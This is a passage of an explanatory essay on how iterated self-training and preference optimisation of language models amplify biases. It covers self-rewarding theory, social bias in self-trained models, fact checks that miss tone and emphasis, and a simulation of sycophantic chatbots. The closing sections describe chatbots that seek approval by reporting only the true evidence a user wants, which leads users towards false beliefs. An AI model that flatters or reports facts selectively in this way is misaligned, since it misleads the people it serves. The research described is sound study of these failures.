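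Restarting from the initial model each round also has limits. Hahm and colleagues did this for five rounds of RLHF, each time adding responses from the latest trained model to the reward model's data. The trained model's bias rose rapidly towards 100% in the first three rounds, more slowly in the fourth and hardly at all in the fifth, because by then both responses in most new pairs had the bias, so neither could be preferred for it. The improvement in response quality also shrank.

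### What the theory of self-rewarding guarantees

A mathematical result seems to support more rounds. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, proved that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor start. Their reward for a response y is the log of the probability that the current model p gives it:

r(y) = log p(y).

The theorem concerns the model's most likely response to a prompt, which they call "optimal". Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they show that the share of prompts for which the final model gives this response a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most

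(1 / (γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)].

Here n is the number of pairs per round and T is the number of rounds. κ measures how unsure the original model is. It is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the probability the original model gives to its most likely response. c is the lowest probability that any model in the series gives to its most likely response, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between that response and the second most likely one.

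Only the second term in the square brackets depends on the original model, and it shrinks exponentially with more rounds. Fu and colleagues prove that after a single round, the worst-case failure rate is at least about √(κ/n), so an unsure model can't become reliable in one round without many samples.

None of this requires the most likely response to be correct. With this reward, the formula for the best possible trained model multiplies each probability by itself raised to the power 1/β, then rescales. If β is 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. Suppose a model gives three answers for the height of Qomolangma.

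| Answer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,868.86 metres (wrong) | 50% | 60% | 71% | 86% | 97% |
| 8,848.86 metres (correct) | 40% | 38% | 29% | 14% | 3% |
| Another wrong figure | 10% | 2% | <1% | <1% | <1% |

The model becomes confident and consistent, as the theorem predicts, but almost never gives the correct answer. The effect of the original model's uncertainty fades, while its initial preference for the wrong height decides the outcome. Fu and colleagues nevertheless describe the process as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. FactTune-MC, which also used the model's confidence as a label, had the same weakness.

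The log-probability reward also differs from the judging in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, where the model graded responses for relevance, completeness and clarity. An improbable response can still get a 5 on that scale. The two rewards also seem to favour opposite lengths. Log-probability tends to favour short responses, as it did with the legal abstentions, but responses in the self-rewarding experiment more than doubled in length. The two rewards may still overlap, because research on self-preference suggests that some judges give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them.

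The guarantee is also weak for long responses. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a 90% probability, the whole response's probability is about 0.003%. A c that small makes the bound useless unless n is very large. Some newer methods do use log-probability as the reward, and the theorem is more relevant to them, especially for short answers. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their detailed results for linear models don't extend to full transformers, the networks behind current language models.

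### Social bias without a judge

Biases that a model already has may behave differently from planted traits. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a small Qwen2.5 model on biographies it had written, without a judge or preference pairs. The model first trained on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions, and then on five rounds of its own. It wrote these either by continuing the first 30 tokens of a real biography or by following three complete examples.

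In the bias test, the model chose between two professions, such as nurse and physician, for a real biography. The gender gap summarises how much its accuracy differed between men and women in the same profession, with larger differences counting more. MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Model | Gender gap | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| After human-written biographies | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| Real openings, continued | 19.4 | 32.1 |
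| Real openings, restarted | 17.9 | 39.1 |
| Three examples, continued | 13.5 | 24.6 |
| Three examples, restarted | 18.9 | 37.3 |

The gap grew in three of the four settings. In the fourth, it rose to 18.8, then fell as the model's general knowledge dropped to about the level of guessing. Restarting protected general knowledge but didn't prevent the bias from growing. With real openings, the restarted model's gap reached 17.5 after one round, so further rounds added little.

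Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before other signs of damage appear. The first round with real openings supports this because the gap rose by about 3 to 4 points while MMLU hardly changed. Later rounds of continued training worsened both. With real openings and continued training, one measure of gender stereotypes doubled, but another rose at first and ended slightly below where it started. The study covers one very small model and one kind of bias, but it shows that self-training can strengthen an existing bias even when no label favours it.

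### What a factual check leaves alone

A check against documents scores only the claims in a response. Two responses that make the same claims in different tones get the same score, so the check doesn't train the model to use either tone more often. If another part of the reward gives one tone a higher score, training can still shift the model toward that tone in every round.

Suppose 40% of a model's responses contain a false claim, 20% are effusive, and the two traits are unrelated. The reward adds a factuality score to a judge's score for style. In each round of training, the factuality score halves the odds of a false claim and the style score raises the odds of an effusive tone by half. After five successive rounds, 2% of responses contain a false claim, but 65% are effusive. A developer who tracked only accuracy would see steady improvement and miss the change in tone.

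In real data, tone and accuracy are often related. The check will also make effusive responses rarer if they contain more false claims, but it may make them more common if they contain fewer claims of any kind. FactTune's answers became less conversational even though its labels used only factual claims. Labels for truth can also have a political slant. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models on several truthfulness datasets and found that the models tended to favour left-leaning statements.

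Emphasis is harder to check than tone because it depends on which true claims a response includes. One account of Qomolangma might mostly describe deaths on the mountain and another mostly successful climbs. If Wikipedia supports every sentence, both get a perfect FactScore. A judge that prefers the account about deaths could make such accounts more common with each round of training, even if every claim in them is true.

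*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates how much true but selective statements can mislead a perfectly rational user. The user starts undecided between a true belief and a false one, and tells a chatbot which one currently seems right. The chatbot sees two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of supporting the truth, and reports one. The user assumes the chatbot chose at random and updates their beliefs accordingly.

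An impartial chatbot reports evidence for the false belief 40% of the time. When the user leans towards that belief, a sycophantic chatbot that can't lie reports evidence for it if at least one of the two pieces supports it, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). The user then leans further towards the false belief and is more likely to hear more evidence for it. Chandra and colleagues liken this chatbot to one that uses RAG but has learned to seek approval. Over 100 exchanges, the sycophantic chatbot that couldn't lie led more users to near-certainty in the false belief than an impartial one did, but fewer than one that could invent evidence.

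The simulation models conversations rather than training, but a preference pipeline could select facts in a similar way if its judge rewards agreement and its fact-checker tests only the claims a response includes. The checker could also penalise important omissions, but someone would have to decide which facts are important, and they couldn't determine that from an encyclopedia.

No published study seems to have measured tone or emphasis over several rounds of DPO with retrieval-checked labels. A useful experiment would run the training with and without the factual check, using the same prompts and judge, and would compare continuing from the latest model each round with restarting from the original. Each round, the researchers would count false claims and measure several traits that the check can't detect, using people or a judge that had no part in the training.
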